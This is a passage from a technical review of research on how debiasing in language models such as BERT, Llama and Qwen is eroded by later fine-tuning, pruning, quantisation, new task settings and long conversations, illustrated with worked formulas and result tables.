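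Liu, Afshari and colleagues also measured how much each attention head contributes to gender bias before debiasing, after debiasing and after fine-tuning, and found that the pattern changed a lot. One head in layer 4 had a strong effect in the original BERT but a weaker one in all the fine-tuned versions. A list of bias heads to prune could therefore be out of date after fine-tuning, so it would be safer to fine-tune first and look for heads afterwards. The researchers' own solution restricts changes during fine-tuning to the heads that debiasing had improved.

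### Newer models

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models from 2024 before and after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, to see whether the fairness they got from their developers' training survived. Nobody had debiased these models separately. The researchers used four fine-tuning methods that train a small set of added numbers. LoRA and IA³ modify the calculations inside the layers, while prompt tuning and P-tuning learn vectors that go in with the input, unlike prompts written in words.

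Across 235 fine-tuned versions, accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions fell significantly, and a quarter of the versions lost 13 points or more. Llama-3-8B began at 57%, and a quarter of its versions lost at least 30 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which began at 95%, held up best. Among the training methods, IA³ caused no significant harm, LoRA was next best, and the two methods that act on the input did worst. Training on code also lowered this accuracy, so data can have this effect without being about people. Some settings used a high learning rate, and the lower rate generally did less damage.

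Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can have a much larger effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting. The rate of bad answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, because the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was wrong. Hypothetically, a model that learns to give men and women different medical advice might start giving them different career advice. The datasets were paired with tests of the same problem, so the figures show how severe the effect can be, not how common it is.

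One response is to debias during the later training instead of before it. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, do this for BERT models with training that guards against poor results for particular groups instead of minimising only the average error. Another is to debias again afterwards. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* reports that its debiasing transfers between variants of a model, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the original bias in place.

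Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found the same stability on a larger scale, measuring bias in over 780 model versions saved at different points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, the long first stage on general text. The overall scores then stayed fairly level, even through the stages that turn a model into a chatbot.

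They also tested whether chat training changes where the bias sits. They added noise to the group word in a sentence, which weakens the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the original activation at one layer and one token, and calculated

share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy),

where each term is the model's preference for the stereotype. If the preference is 0.5 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.4 after the repair, that activation recovers 75% of it. The pattern was largely the same before and after chat training. This is encouraging for pruning, since parts found in a base model might still be the right ones in the chat version. It doesn't contradict the shifting heads in BERT, because this test covered whole layers and blocks of layers and not individual heads.

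The evidence from Yahia and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. The later stages they studied were meant to make models helpful and accurate, and targeted fine-tuning has changed bias scores a great deal in other studies. Pre-training also affects bias unpredictably. Ten models trained with the same recipe and different random seeds had overall CrowS-Pairs scores within 4 points of each other, but their scores for physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. A developer who trains a new version from scratch will have to measure its biases and look for its bias neurons again.

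### Pruning for speed

Companies also prune models to make them cheaper to run. In that case, they try to preserve the model's behaviour rather than correct it.

SparseGPT removes individual weights that barely affect each layer's output on some sample text, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. A small change in that output can still change the model's answer when "not stated" and the name of a group are almost equally likely. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which pruned models increasingly named a religious group when the text gave no basis for it. But other researchers have found that compression can reduce toxicity and stereotypes.

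Debias-SparseGPT adds contrastive prompt pairs to the choice of weights. If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two halves of the pairs, and ΔX is the difference between them, the method computes

H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2ΔXΔXᵀ,

and gives each weight w the score w² / (2[H⁻¹]), using the entry of H⁻¹ for that weight's input. It removes the weights with the lowest scores. Without the last term in H, this is essentially SparseGPT.

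In this example, two weights have size 1, and we ignore any correlation between their inputs, so each score is half the matching entry in H. The first weight's input is 2 for both prompts, and the second's is 0 for one prompt and 2 for the other.

| Weight | SparseGPT score | Debias-SparseGPT score |
|---|---|---|
| First (same input for both groups) | 4 | 4 |
| Second (different input) | 2 | 6 |

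SparseGPT removes the second weight, while Debias-SparseGPT keeps it and removes the first. Martra and colleagues also look for parts that respond differently to the two prompts, but delete them. Debias-SparseGPT keeps them so that the compressed model treats the groups as the original did, which means that even perfect compression would preserve any bias in the original.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with SparseGPT first and Debias-SparseGPT second in each cell. UnQover is a test like the ambiguous half of BBQ. Both bias columns show how often the model correctly declined to name anyone, so higher is better.

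| Weights removed | Perplexity | UnQover | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.14 | 73.2 | 86.3 |
| 25%, anywhere | 7.36 / 7.37 | 72.4 / 73.4 | 86.8 / 86.6 |
| 1 in every 4 | 7.92 / 7.92 | 70.6 / 74.4 | 85.4 / 86.6 |
| 50%, anywhere | 9.59 / 9.67 | 78.4 / 80.4 | 82.5 / 82.5 |
| 2 in every 4 | 15.89 / 16.17 | 28.5 / 24.9 | 64.1 / 66.7 |

The differences between the methods are mostly small. Removing 2 weights in every 4 hurts the model much more than removing half the weights without that restriction, but it suits the hardware and raised speed from 27.5 to 73.1 tokens per second in the researchers' test. With this pattern, Debias-SparseGPT did worse than SparseGPT on UnQover, and both scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Adding 256 ordinary conversations to the sample text raised the scores to 42.5% for SparseGPT and 47.3% for Debias-SparseGPT, still far below the original model's 73.2%.

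With a quarter of its weights removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.5 on UnQover using Debias-SparseGPT and 35.6 using SparseGPT, compared with 30.1 for the full model. This is the most surprising result, because a method designed to preserve the original model's behaviour shouldn't double its score. The researchers suggest that the full model had very low confidence in its answers. The correct answer on UnQover is always "not stated", so part of the gain could also come from a general tendency to decline to answer.

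Proskurina and colleagues compressed ordinary released models, so their results don't show whether compression undoes earlier debiasing. Zeroed neurons should stay zeroed, because both methods leave zeros unchanged. Small changes from fine-tuning or weight editing are more likely to be lost through rounding, another way to compress a model. If debiasing moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.47 and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.1, both values are stored as 0.5, which erases the change.

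### Unfamiliar questions and long conversations

A treatment can also fail when the questions change, even if the model doesn't. Removing neurons, as Ma and colleagues did, reduced bias much less when the neurons had been identified in other settings. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found a similar limit in the safety training of commercial models, which reduced bias on tasks that look like bias tests but left stereotypes intact on tasks that don't. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly against stereotypes when answering questions, but some other combinations of model and task leaned toward them. Grok-4.1, which had less of this training, gave mostly stereotyped answers on every task.

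It is harder to tell whether the effect lasts through long conversations. In *FairMT-Bench* (2024), bias generally grew from turn to turn and jumped in the last turn. But the user's messages follow a script that builds toward a biased answer, so the script, rather than the conversation's length, may explain the growth.

In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 240 stereotypes in ten-turn conversations. GPT-4o mini played the user and wrote each message in response to the model's last reply. The share of biased replies rose and fell with no clear trend, but 8% to 11% of conversations had their first biased reply after turn five, and bias often disappeared and came back.

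Late bias like this can appear even if a model's rate of biased replies stays constant. If each reply has a 4% chance of being biased, 18% of conversations will contain a biased reply by turn five and 34% by turn ten. Llama-3.1-8B was biased on 4% of single questions and in 19% of five-turn conversations, close to what a constant rate would give. The match is partly luck, since the questions differed, and the same calculation predicts far more bias than Qwen3-8B showed. A debiasing treatment that fails on 1% of replies would fail at least once in about 10% of ten-turn conversations.

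A debiasing prompt works only while it is in the input and the model follows it. *Bias after Prompting* found that no such prompt consistently broke the link between a model's original biases and its biases after prompting, so a prompt can lower the overall level of bias but leave the same pattern.

Models also tend to follow an early instruction less closely as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. A likely cause is that the model's attention is spread over the instruction and everything that came after it. A 50-token instruction makes up 10% of a 500-token conversation but 0.5% of a 10,000-token one. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that the decline doesn't have to continue, and represents drift as random movement that stays within limits.

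Steering can fade over a long conversation even though it acts on every token. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a model's steering on single replies, found that the steering's overall score was down to 0.75 by turn ten, while a version trained on longer conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

None of these drift studies used an instruction to avoid bias, so how quickly a debiasing prompt loses its effect is still unknown. Repeating the instruction with every message is a simple precaution. In BiasFreeBench, the warning that worked well in conversations came at the end of the question, just before the model's reply. A revision prompt should also keep working if the developer applies it to every reply.

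### What undoes each method

| Method | What can undo it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Training that rewards the removed behaviour; questions from a new setting | Relearning measured for place names, not bias; weaker effects in new settings measured for racial bias |
| Fine-tuning | Later training on biased or even harmless data; possibly rounding | Mixed results in BERT-type models; clear losses of fairness in chat models that had no separate debiasing |
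| Weight editing | Later training; possibly rounding | Expected from how it works |
| Steering | Switching it off; later training that changes the model's internal directions; long conversations | Fading measured for one learned method, not for bias; the effect of later training is a guess |
| Prompting | Deleting the instruction; a conversation long enough for the model to stop following it | The first is certain; drift measured for other instructions, not debiasing ones |
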